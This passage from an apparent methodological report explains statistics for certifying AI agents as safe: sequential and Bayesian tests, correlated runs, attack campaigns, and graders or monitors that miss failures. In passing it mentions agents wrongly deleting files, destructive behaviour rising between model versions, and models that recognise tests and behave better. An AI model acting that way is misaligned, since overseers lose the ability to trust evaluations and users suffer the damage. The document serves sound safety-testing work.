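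Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that someone who keeps checking an ordinary significance test is certain to get a significant result eventually, even when there is nothing to find. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (2026) simulates this over a limited period, using a system that succeeded 89% of the time, too rarely to deserve a certificate. A test designed for a single use, but applied repeatedly as results came in, wrongly certified the system in 56 of 1,000 runs. An exact test that divided its permitted error among the checks certified it in none of them.

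Abraham Wald's sequential test, published in 1945, lets testers look after every trial. It can be understood as a series of bets against the claim that the agent is at the limit. For a limit of 1 in 1,000 and a hoped-for rate of 1 in 10,000, it works like this:

1. The tester starts with a stake of 1.
2. After each clean trial, the tester multiplies the stake by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009.
3. After each failure, the tester multiplies it by 0.0001/0.001, or 0.1.
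4. If the stake reaches 20, the tester certifies the agent.

If the agent's failure rate is exactly at the limit, the bets are fair, and if it is higher, they lose money on average. In either case, the chance of ever turning a stake of 1 into 20 is at most 1 in 20, which is where the 5% comes from. This bound holds no matter when the tester stops.

With no failures, the stake reaches 20 after 3,327 trials, which is 332 more than the fixed test needs. In return, the tester can look at the results at any time. Each failure adds about 2,560 trials but does not end the test. An agent with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 will always pass eventually, after about 4,470 trials on average. Under the fixed plan that allows one failure, the test takes 4,742 trials and this agent still fails it 8% of the time. The tester can also give up at any point, for instance when the money runs out, without adding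 to the risk of false certification.

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) built a certificate of this kind for groups of AI agents working together. In their simulations, the false certification rate never exceeded 4.71% for any bet size they used, and with the best size the method became Wald's test. The trials need not be independent, as long as, for an agent that should not pass, the chance of failure on each trial is at least the limit given everything that has happened so far.

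Zhou and colleagues extend the betting approach to audits in which the tester also chooses each case based on earlier results. Their method sometimes reached a conclusion after as few as 20 observations, but it tests whether the system performs badly on some sizeable group of cases, not how often it fails overall. Finding such a group shows that the system is not robust, while passing the audit shows only that this auditor's strategy did not find one. A pass supports a general claim of robustness only if the strategy would eventually find any such group that existed.

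### Testing again after a fix

After a failure, developers usually change the instructions or retrain the model and then repeat the test, rather than just run more trials. If each version's true failure rate is still at the limit, each has a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of three versions passes is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. With ten versions it is 40%.

These are worst cases. If the first fix works, the later versions should pass, and the 5% risk still applies to each test on its own. But the developer releases whichever version passes, and a reader who sees only the final clean result cannot tell whether the fix worked or the third attempt was lucky. Repeating the test on the same tasks makes this worse, because the developer may have fixed the agent's behaviour only on those tasks.

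One remedy is to apply the Bonferroni correction to attempts instead of categories. If the total permitted error is 5%, each of three attempts gets about 1.7%, and a limit of 1 in 1,000 then needs 4,093 clean trials per attempt instead of 2,995. If the developer does not know how many attempts it will need, it can use a shrinking series of permitted errors. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) gives a series whose sum stays within the chosen total however many tests are run. For a total of 5%, the first test gets about 2.5%, the second 0.65% and the third 0.31%. At a limit of 1 in 1,000, the number of clean trials needed rises with each test, from about 3,700 to 5,030 to 5,780.

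Trials from before the fix cannot normally count towards the new total. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) notes that a redesign after a fatal crash could make the earlier data obsolete. To reuse any of that data, the developer needs an argument about how the two versions' failure rates are related. A follow-up study, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), makes such an argument part of the calculation.

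Testers can avoid starting again by changing what they measure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) assumes that developers can deal with a kind of failure once they have seen it. The remaining risk is the chance that the next run will show a new kind. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate the chance that the next animal they meet will belong to a species not yet recorded.

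In Li and colleagues' method, the tester draws a task, runs the agent, and records whether the run contained a new failure, meaning one that the existing fixes would not have prevented. A betting calculation then gives an upper bound on the chance of another new failure. The bound holds at every step, so the tester can check it after each run and stop when it falls below a chosen limit. On records of real coding agents, this method gave tighter upper bounds than the standard species-counting method, even when the standard method's bound had to hold at only one step.

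The guarantee depends on the fixes working. If one doesn't, the agent can keep failing in ways already seen, and the bound does not include those failures. The method also assumes that a failure, once fixed, never counts as new again, and that the agent otherwise stays the same. A filter that blocks one dangerous command nearly meets this condition, but retraining the model may not, since it can change the agent's behaviour on every task.

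## Combining a clean test with prior evidence

A 95% upper bound does not give the probability that a particular agent's failure rate is below the limit. A Bayesian calculation does, but it needs one more input. The assessor must supply a *prior*, a probability distribution for how plausible each failure rate was before the test. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Give every possible failure rate p its prior weight.
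2. Multiply each weight by (1 − p)^n, the chance that an agent with that rate would pass all n trials.
3. Divide by the total, so that the new weights add up to one.

The result is the *posterior* distribution. This calculation extends Kaur's update of the odds between two failure rates to all possible rates at once. From the posterior, an assessor can calculate the average failure rate, the probability that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, or the threshold that the agent's failure rate has only a 5% probability of exceeding.

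### How much the choice of prior matters

The uniform prior gives every failure rate from 0 to 1 the same weight. After n clean trials, the posterior mean is 1/(n + 2) and the 95% upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)). This limit equals the confidence bound for n + 1 clean trials, so it is again close to 3/n. For the company's 200 runs, the limit is 1.48% and the confidence bound is 1.49%. The two are nearly equal, but anyone who accepts the uniform prior can say there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 1.48%.

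The Jeffreys prior weights each failure rate p in proportion to 1/√(p(1 − p)), so rates near 0 and 1 get the most weight. After n clean trials, the posterior mean is 0.5/(n + 1) and the 95% upper limit is about 1.9/n. Zhao and colleagues note that regulatory guidance suggests both priors. A third prior treats each order of magnitude as equally likely, so a rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 is as plausible as one between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. The table applies all three priors to 200 clean trials, with the third running from one in a million to 1.

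| Prior | Chance of a rate below 1 in 1,000, before the test | The same chance after the test | Mean failure rate after the test | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.1% | 18% | 0.50% | 1.48% |
| Jeffreys | 2% | 47% | 0.25% | 0.95% |
| Equal weight per order of magnitude | 50% | 85% | 0.06% | 0.33% |

The mean rates differ by a factor of eight, although the test result is the same. If the agent had failed in 20 of the 200 trials, the three means would have been 10.4%, 10.2% and 10.0%, because failures show roughly what the rate is. A clean test only rules out high rates, so the prior determines how the remaining probability is spread among the low ones.

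Littlewood and Strigini found in 1993 that the usual prior for representing complete ignorance breaks down at exactly zero failures, because the posterior weights no longer add up to a finite total. The third prior in the table approaches this problem as its range extends toward zero. Extending it down to one in a billion lowers the mean from 0.06% to 0.03%, and extending it further can bring the mean arbitrarily close to zero. The uniform prior avoids this problem but is hardly neutral. It implies, before any test, that the agent will fail half the time on average, which few developers would believe about an agent they were thinking of releasing.

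### Predicting the next runs

A posterior also gives the chance that future runs will be free of failures. Under a uniform prior, the chance that the next trial passes after n clean ones is (n + 1)/(n + 2). This is the *rule of succession*, which Pierre-Simon Laplace used in the eighteenth century to calculate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. The formula leaves out any knowledge of what causes the sunrise, and Laplace added that the chance is far higher for someone who has that knowledge.

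For the next m trials, the assessor averages (1 − p)^m over the posterior and gets

P(no failures in the next m trials) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

After 200 clean runs, the company has a 50% chance of getting through the next 200 without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern for hours of operation, where a system that has run for any length of time without failing has a 50% chance of running that long again without a failure.

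The chance of avoiding failure falls sharply when an agent is used far more than it was tested. Under a uniform prior, the chance of a million more clean runs after the first 1,000 is 1,001/1,001,001, or about 0.1%. Nearly all of this chance comes from the small probability that the failure rate is around one in a million or lower. The Jeffreys prior gives such low rates more weight, so under it the chance is about 3%.

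### Using only a partial belief

Few assessors could defend a complete prior, which assigns a weight to every possible failure rate. They are more likely to have grounds for a single statement, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000". Many priors fit that statement, and *conservative Bayesian inference* uses the one that gives the least support to the claim being assessed.

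Zhao and colleagues prove what this worst prior looks like. Let θ be the assessor's confidence that the rate is no higher than a target ε, and let p be the limit in the claim, which must be higher than ε. After n clean trials:

1. The worst prior puts all of θ exactly at ε, because among the rates that meet the target, an agent at ε is the least likely to pass.
2. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above p, because among the rates that break the limit, those are the most likely to pass.
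3. The probability that the rate is within the limit is therefore at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that an agent's failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000, and wants to claim with 95% confidence that it is at most 1 in 1,000. The assessor starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the agent meets the 1 in 1,000 limit, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply the odds by 4.75. In the worst case, each clean trial multiplies them by about 1.00099, so 1,574 clean trials are enough. Without the prior, the zero-failure test requires 2,995.

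| Prior confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 | Clean trials for 95% confidence in 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,191 |
| 50% | 2,973 |
| 80% | 1,574 |
| 90% | 755 |
| 95% | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues stress that the two kinds of 95% have different meanings, though people use both to decide whether to accept a system. For driverless cars, Kalra and Paddock required 275 million miles without a death. In Zhao and colleagues' analysis, that requirement falls to 69 million miles if the assessor is 90% confident beforehand that the cars are a hundred times safer than people, and rises to 476 million if that confidence is 10%.

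In the last row of the agent table, the company needs no test because it is already as confident as it wants to be. Readers of a safety claim that combines a prior with a test should examine the grounds for the prior at least as closely as the test.

No number of clean trials can support a claim stricter than ε, because the assessor has stated no belief about how failure rates are distributed below ε. Claims only slightly weaker than ε also require many trials. With the same 80% belief, a claim of 1 in 50,000 takes about 155,800 clean trials, slightly more than the 149,786 required without a prior.

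If a failure occurs during the test, a strong prior can increase the number of trials needed. Suppose the assessor also accepts that the rate cannot be below one in a billion. After one failure, the 80% sits at that floor under the worst prior. A failure would have been almost impossible at that rate, so it counts heavily against the agent being safe. The company then needs about 15,400 trials in total, compared with 4,742 for the ordinary plan that allows one failure. Without a floor, no number of further clean trials would be enough.

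The worst prior also depends on what the assessor wants to claim. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, work out the worst case for the chance of future runs without a failure. Under a uniform prior, 4,602 clean trials give a 90% chance that the next 500 will also be clean. They then keep only three facts from that prior: the probabilities it assigns to failure rates below one in a million, between one in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. The same claim then requires 49,322 clean trials. The uniform prior required fewer trials mostly because of its exact shape, for which an assessor would rarely have evidence.

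These calculations assume independent trials, but *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends the conservative method to correlated trials.

### What could justify a belief about an agent

The best prior evidence usually comes from a part of the system that is simpler than the language model. Zhao and colleagues argue that engineers cannot yet prove a car's machine-learning software is correct, but may be able to verify a separate safety system that only has to stop the car. The equivalent for the company's agent could be an access control that blocks deletions outside a working folder. Engineers can inspect its rules and try to break it without running the agent.

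A number such as 80% needs evidence beyond the inspection itself. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that later turned out to be free of safety faults, and then lowering it to allow for doubts about the data. If 20 earlier deployments used the same kind of access control and 18 had no wrongful deletions in long use, the company could reasonably start at 90% and might lower it to 80%.

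Littlewood and Strigini were sceptical of arguments from a developer's track record. They applied the rule of succession to development methods. If a method has produced ten sufficiently reliable products out of ten, the expected chance that the eleventh will be reliable enough is 11/12, leaving about an 8% chance that it won't be. They thought even this estimate was optimistic, because nobody has a good measure of how similar two software projects are. Agents raise the same problem, since one that tidies folders and one that answers customers may fail for different reasons even if they share a model.

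Layers of protection can also give false confidence. If an agent attempts a wrongful deletion in 1 run in 1,000 and a monitor misses 1 attempt in 1,000, multiplying the two rates gives one wrongful deletion per million runs. The true rate is that low only if the monitor misses no more than 1 in 1,000 of this agent's attempts. Both may be language models, and a misleading file name that causes the agent to attempt a wrongful deletion could also fool the monitor.

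Butler and Finelli showed how hard it is to detect such shared failures by testing. In their example, each of several separately written programs fails once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would still probably show no joint failure, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the programs were independent. Butler and Finelli also cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict.

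The prior must also come from evidence other than the test. If the company is 80% confident because it has seen the agent complete the 1,574 test tasks, it can't use those same runs to raise its confidence to 95%.

### Evidence from earlier versions

Developers often replace models, and counting the old version's runs as the new version's can hide a serious change. Suppose an old version had 10,000 clean runs and the new one fails in 2 of its first 200. Pooling the data under a uniform prior gives a mean failure rate of 0.03%, although the new version has failed in 1% of its runs. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) warns that the more data there is on the old system, the more slowly such an estimate moves towards the new system's failure rate. It recommends modelling the expected change between the two systems, which requires expert judgement.

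Zhao and colleagues do this conservatively. The assessor states a belief about the old version, as before, and a separate confidence that the new version is no worse. In the worst case, any remaining doubt belongs to a situation in which the old version was nearly perfect and the new one is just over the limit, so the old version's clean runs do nothing to reduce it. The next table applies their formula to a company whose old version has passed the 1,574 trials that its 80% belief required:

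| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean trials on the new version |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 231 |
| 95% | 864 |
| 80% | 2,070 |

At 80%, the new version needs more trials than the old one did, because the company had a direct belief about the old version's failure rate but has only a comparison with the old version for the new one. If it could justify the same direct belief about the new version, for instance because the same access control protects the folders, it could ignore the old runs and would need only 1,574 trials.

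More testing of the old version helps only up to a point. A very long clean record makes it increasingly plausible that the old version was exceptionally good, but it isn't evidence against a new version being worse. Destructive behaviour rose roughly sixfold from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, so high confidence in an update also requires evidence about the update itself.

Old logs can supply some of that evidence. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes rerunning a new model on the recorded inputs with the same random seeds. If the new model takes the same actions throughout and nothing else in the system has changed, the logged outcome still applies. Once it acts differently, the log no longer shows what would have happened next. Suppose the new model departs from the log in 100 of 1,000 clean runs, and the developer has no comparable cases. The new model could then fail in any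 number of those 100 runs, from none to all. The developer has to rerun them from the point of departure or accept that the failure rate across the 1,000 runs could be anywhere from 0 to 10%.

### Very low failure rates

Safety engineers argued in the early 1990s that testing alone cannot establish the failure rates required of the most critical software. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that someone with no prior belief would need to see a system run for a billion hours without failure to give it an even chance of surviving another billion. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated that the first failure in their example would take an average of 114,155 years to appear with ten copies running, and would still take 114 years with 10,000.

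Fixing faults during testing and extrapolating the improvement doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli took a program whose failure probability per input had dropped from 98% to 0.08% over six versions. If the trend continued, the program would meet an aircraft-level requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the last fault would take about 340,000 years. The common faults show up early, so each later one takes longer to find.

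Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that are used slowly and can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could be enough. Agents benefit somewhat from this exception because developers can run many copies in parallel. Supporting a limit of one failure in a billion runs takes about 3 billion trials without a failure. With 10,000 copies and ten minutes per run, those trials would take less than six years, but at $2 a run they would cost $6 billion.

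Prior evidence reduces the testing needed far less than one might hope. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a person who concludes after 1,000 clean hours that a system has an even chance of running for a million more must already have given it a 46% chance before the test. The conservative method leads to the same conclusion. If an assessor is 80% confident that an agent fails less than once in a billion runs, a million clean trials support only 80.1% confidence in the weaker claim that it fails less than once in 100 million.

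At these rates, then, the claim rests almost entirely on the prior, so the prior needs support from other evidence. Evidence about design can sometimes provide it, because it may rule out a failure altogether. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini argued that good development practice is evidence for the "probability of perfection", the probability that the failure cannot happen, and not for any particular low failure rate. Salako and Muhammad give a formula that includes this probability. Suppose the company is 90% sure that its access control makes wrongful deletion impossible, and has no view about the failure rate otherwise. After 1,000 clean runs, the chance of a million more clean runs is at least 90%, whereas the uniform prior gave 0.1%.

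That 90% is almost exactly the company's confidence in the access control before the test. It is also hard to check because, according to Littlewood and Strigini, nobody collects data on how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false. Even if the figure is right, a 10% chance of a fault in the protection may be far too high for a system that could destroy a production database.

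Testing can reduce this remaining doubt if the fault would cause frequent failures. If a misconfigured access control led to wrongful deletions in 1% of runs, 200 clean runs would lower the probability of that fault from 10% to about 1.5%. If it caused one wrongful deletion in a million runs, the same 200 clean runs would leave the probability at almost exactly 10%.

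## Correcting for related runs and missed failures

The company's 200 clean runs count as 200 trials only if the runs are independent and the grader would have noticed every wrongful deletion. Runs of an agent often share a scenario, and graders often miss failures. Each problem makes the true upper bound on the failure rate higher than the one calculated from 200 trials.

### Repeated runs of the same scenario

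Suppose a developer writes 10 scenarios, runs an agent 100 times on each, and sees no failures. If the 1,000 runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.3%. But runs of one scenario share the same files, instructions and traps, so they tend to end the same way. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures this tendency. It is 0 if runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different ones, and 1 if all runs of a scenario have the same outcome. If the overall failure rate is p and one run of a scenario fails, another run of that scenario fails with probability p + ρ(1 − p). With a failure rate of 1% and a correlation of 0.1, that probability is 10.9%.

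Correlation makes the observed failure rate vary more from one test to the next. The variance grows by a factor called the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the *effective number of trials*, the number of independent trials that would carry as much information. With 100 runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 10.9. The effective number of trials for 1,000 runs is then about 92, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to 3.2%.

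This correction is only approximate. The design effect describes the variance, but the bound depends on the chance of seeing no failures at all, and two agents with the same failure rate and correlation can differ in that. The *beta-binomial model* calculates the chance directly. It gives each scenario its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ. The chance that a scenario shows no failures in m runs is

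b/(a + b) · (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) · … · (b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1).

Each factor is the chance that the next run passes, given that all earlier runs of that scenario passed. For 10 scenarios, the chance of a clean test is the product of these factors, raised to the tenth power. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper bound of 1.3%, well below the 3.2% from the design effect.

The beta distribution is an assumption. Suppose instead that the agent fails in 13% of runs on 26% of scenarios and never fails on the rest. The correlation is still 0.1, but the average failure rate is 3.4%, and there is a 5% chance that the developer picks 10 scenarios on which the agent never fails. No other pattern of failure rates with this correlation gives a higher bound.

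The developer also needs a value for ρ. A test without failures cannot supply one, because identical outcomes contain no information about whether failures cluster, so the value has to come from another source, such as an earlier version of the agent that did fail. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured the correlation on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools, by running each question 64 times. It ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easiest. These figures describe correct answers, and unsafe acts may cluster more or less. The table applies these correlations to the 1,000 clean runs.

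| Correlation within scenarios | Effective trials | Bound from the design effect | Beta-binomial bound | Highest bound for any pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 92 | 3.2% | 1.3% | 3.4% |
| 0.3 | 33 | 8.8% | 3.2% | 9.5% |
| 0.77 | 13 | 20.7% | 12.0% | 21.2% |
| 1 | 10 | 25.9% | 25.9% | 25.9% |

Kaur recommends reporting two bounds: the exact bound for the actual number of runs, and a bound from a model of the correlation between runs, such as the beta-binomial. Kaur advises against putting the effective number of runs into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which is defined for a whole number of independent trials.

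If the developer wants an upper bound on the share of scenarios in which the agent always fails, there are only 10 trials and the bound is 26%, whatever the correlation. Repeating each scenario more times would not lower the bound, because a single run is enough to expose such a scenario.

Adding scenarios is usually better than adding repeats. Mustahsan and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of runs, the variance of the average score is lowest when testers use as many tasks as they can. In their example, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each. If the developer with 1,000 runs spread them over 200 scenarios, then at a correlation of 0.3 the design effect would fall from 30.7 to 2.2, and the bound from 8.8% to about 0.7%. With 1,000 independently drawn scenarios, each run once, the bound would be 0.3% for any correlation.

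The scenarios themselves may also be related. For *OPENAGENTSAFETY*, Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025) wrote 80 tasks by hand and used GPT-4o to expand them into a benchmark of 356, varying the people and social setting but keeping the central difficulty and the tools. No agent tested came close to passing all 356, but if one did, the bound would be 0.8% if each task counted as a trial and 3.7% if each original and its variants counted as one. The 0.8% bound would be right only if the agent's behaviour on one variant did not help predict its behaviour on the others.

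### Attack campaigns

The 100 probes of an attack campaign count as one trial because each builds on the answers to earlier probes and all of them depend on one person's ideas. If the attacker never thinks of hiding an instruction in a spreadsheet, none of the 100 probes will test for it. Kaur explains that to get a second trial, testers have to start again with a different attacker or random seed and carry nothing over.

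If testers wrongly counted a campaign's 100 unsuccessful probes as 100 trials, they would report an upper bound of 3% on the success rate. Counted correctly as one trial, the campaign excludes only success rates above 95%. Five unsuccessful campaigns would lower the bound to 45%. Kaur considers counting probes as trials the most likely way for evaluators to misuse this arithmetic in their own favour.

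The two bounds also apply to different rates. The bound from campaigns is an upper limit on the chance that a new attacker with 100 probes gets through, which is what a company expecting determined attackers needs to know. A company worried about ordinary mistakes would use separate tasks as trials. In each case, testers should be able to repeat a trial from the start without carrying over anything that might have decided the first outcome.

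### One run per prompt

Running each prompt only once avoids correlated repeats, but it can hide how many prompts are risky. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models, without any tricks to get around the safety training. They first took one "greedy" answer to each request, with the model always choosing the most probable next word. They then drew 10,000 random answers to each request and used another model to judge whether any was harmful.

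| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the number of requests with a harmful answer rose from 5 to about 230. Qwen2.5-7B at first gave harmful answers to more requests than Llama-3.1-8B did, but to fewer once each request had more than 1,000 answers.

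The judge's false alarms could explain part of the rise. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then 63% of requests that drew only harmless answers would still show at least one "harmful" answer. But its false-alarm rate on Olmo's answers must have been much lower, since only 17.9% of requests had any flagged answer. Unless the judge was much less accurate on Llama's answers, most of Llama's 74% is real.

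Sampling one random answer to each of many prompts gives a fair estimate of the average failure rate, so these figures are not a reason to go back to repeating a few prompts. But it does not show how many of the prompts are safe. A model that answers a request harmfully once in 2,000 attempts will nearly always pass a single try, but a persistent user can keep asking until it fails. A greedy answer is even weaker evidence about that risk, because most products give users random answers, and repeating a greedy run tends to produce the same answer.

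A developer who cares about both can run most prompts once and repeat those that seem most dangerous. Brute-force sampling required more than three million answers per model in this experiment, and Angell and colleagues went on to develop a more efficient estimate using importance sampling.

### Doubt about independence

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* extends the conservative Bayesian method to cases where an assessor may not know whether the trials are related. Alongside the failure rate p, its model has a second parameter, λ, for the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. If λ equals p, the trials are independent. If λ is 1, every trial in a test has the same outcome, so the chance of seeing no failures is 1 − p however long the test is. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would then pass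 a million trials 99.9% of the time.

Under the worst prior, even a small doubt of this kind eventually outweighs the clean record. Take the earlier assessor who was 80% confident that an agent fails at most once in 100,000 trials and wanted 95% confidence in a limit of 1 in 1,000. With independent trials, 1,574 clean ones were enough. If the assessor also allows a 5% chance that the trials are positively correlated, no number of clean trials is enough:

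| Clean trials | Confidence that the rate is within 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 1,574 | 91% |
| 6,000 | 94% |
| 100,000 | 85% |
| 300,000 | 44% |

Confidence falls because even an agent with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would probably have failed at least once in 300,000 independent trials. The longer the record stays clean, the more likely it is that the tests could not have revealed a failure, perhaps because they were unusually easy or because the grader missed failures.

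Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that confidence levels off instead of falling to zero when the system may have no faults at all. If the company is 90% sure that its access control makes wrongful deletion impossible, and allows a 5% chance that runs are positively correlated, its worst-case confidence rises towards a limit of about 95%.

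They also found that a long test with a few isolated failures can support more confidence than one with none. Such failures are evidence that the trials don't all share one outcome, and they show that the grader can detect a failure. Developers can draw varied tasks, reset the system before each run, and check the grader separately instead of waiting for such failures or accepting the worst prior.

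### Failures that the grader misses

A grader's *sensitivity*, s, is the share of real failures that it detects. If the failure rate is p, a run ends in a detected failure with probability ps, so the chance of detecting no failures in n runs is (1 − ps)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper bound on p of about 3/(ns), so there is no bound if the sensitivity could be zero. For the company's 200 runs, the bound is 1.5% with a perfect grader, 1.7% with a sensitivity of 90% and 7.4% with a sensitivity of 20%.

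Vets face the same problem when they certify that a herd or country is free from a disease after every animal in a sample has tested negative. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions* also includes false positives in the formula, so the chance of a positive result becomes ps + (1 − p)(1 − c), where c is the *specificity*, the share of healthy cases the test correctly clears. According to *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024), vets usually assume perfect specificity because they investigate every positive result until they have confirmed or dismissed it. Agent testers can do the same by reading every run that the grader flags. If the reader sometimes dismisses real failures, s has to account for those mistakes too. For example, if the grader catches 90% of failures and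 the reader upholds 95% of those, the combined sensitivity is about 86%.

When a grader flags some runs, testers can correct the observed rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

corrected rate = (observed rate + c − 1)/(s + c − 1).

With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, the formula corrects an observed failure rate of 5% to 3.8%. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, uses the formula to lower its estimate because its grader flags too many runs. If the grader flags nothing, however, the formula gives zero or a negative number for any sensitivity above 1 − c, so it can't reveal failures the grader missed.

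Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe such a grader at their own company. The company's agent takes food and drink orders in conversation, and an automated check passes or fails each conversation. The check flagged none of 100 conversations, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. Most were quality problems, such as mishandled orders, though one group of defects elsewhere in the study involved allergens and stock.

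The model inside the grader had often detected the problems. In a larger set of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. But its scoring sheet had no category for mistakes with the cart or the confirmation step, so the model filed 113 of 114 such notes under "brand voice". The final check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke one of a few fixed rules, and it didn't use the scores. Testing the model alone would therefore have made the grader look much better than it was.

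### Planting failures to test the grader

Testers can measure sensitivity with *positive controls*, systems or transcripts known to contain the failure. The company could copy 20 of its clean runs, delete from each copy a file that the agent should have kept, and send the copies through the whole grading process. If the grader catches all 20, the 95% lower confidence bound on the sensitivity s solves s^20 = 0.05, which gives 86%. If it misses one, the lower bound falls to 78%. To show with the same confidence that sensitivity is above 95%, the grader would have to catch 59 planted failures without missing any.

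Dividing the 1.49% bound for 200 runs by 86% gives 1.7%, but with only 90% confidence, because each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of error. To keep 95% confidence, the company can allow each bound a 2.5% chance of error. The sensitivity is then at least 83%, the rate of detected failures is at most 1.8%, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 2.2%.

The planted failures must resemble the ones that might really occur, and they must differ from each other. If the grader compares only file names, for example, testing it on 20 planted deletions will not show that it misses emptied files. Twenty copies of the same deletion amount to one trial, as repeated runs of a scenario may. If the company is worried about five kinds of failure, it needs a separate set of planted failures for each.

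Testers also have to check whether the tasks can provoke a failure. The company could give the same 200 tasks to an older version of the agent that is known to delete files wrongly. If the older version also passes them all, the tasks may never create the situation in which it fails, and the new version's passing them is little evidence that it is safe.

Kaur describes this using two *elicitation rates*. The first, q₁, is the chance that the test procedure produces a detected failure in an unsafe system, and the second, q₀, is the same chance for an acceptably safe one. They take the place of the two failure rates in the likelihood ratio, so a clean trial multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by

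(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

A grader that misses failures lowers both rates. If it misses half of them in the earlier attack campaign, the rates fall from 90% and 10% to 45% and 5%, and the ratio rises from 0.11 to 0.58. Having few positive controls also leaves q₁ uncertain. If an attack succeeds in 9 of 10 campaigns against a model known to be unsafe, the 95% lower bound on q₁ is 61%. Using that bound and keeping q₀ at 10% gives a ratio of 0.44.

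According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build models known to have a dangerous capability, but almost none report how often their tests succeed in eliciting it. q₀ is harder to estimate because it requires a model already known to be acceptably safe. Testers can put an upper limit on q₀ instead, but this understates the value of a clean result. If the model under test recognises that it is being tested and behaves better, while the control model doesn't, the measured q₁ will be too high, and adding more controls will not fix this.

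### Measured disagreement between graders

Different graders have sometimes produced very different results on the same agent runs. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked more than 2,000 runs in two ways. A program searched the agents' actions for forbidden ones, and a language model read the full transcripts together with the program's code. The language model missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the program found. When it was also given the servers' logs, it missed the same 12 and added two false alarms.

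That is a sensitivity of 56% for this kind of violation, although with only 27 cases the true figure could be from about 35% to 75%. At 56%, the company's upper bound for 200 clean runs would be 2.7%. The program was also an imperfect standard, because it could find only actions that someone had thought to forbid.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared the safety judgments of the language model GPT-4.1 with those of human experts on a sample of 100 agent runs. The experts called 71.7% of the runs unsafe and GPT-4.1 called 35.9% unsafe, so it detected at most about half of the failures the experts found. It often missed cases in which the agent carried out an unsafe request without agreeing to it in words.

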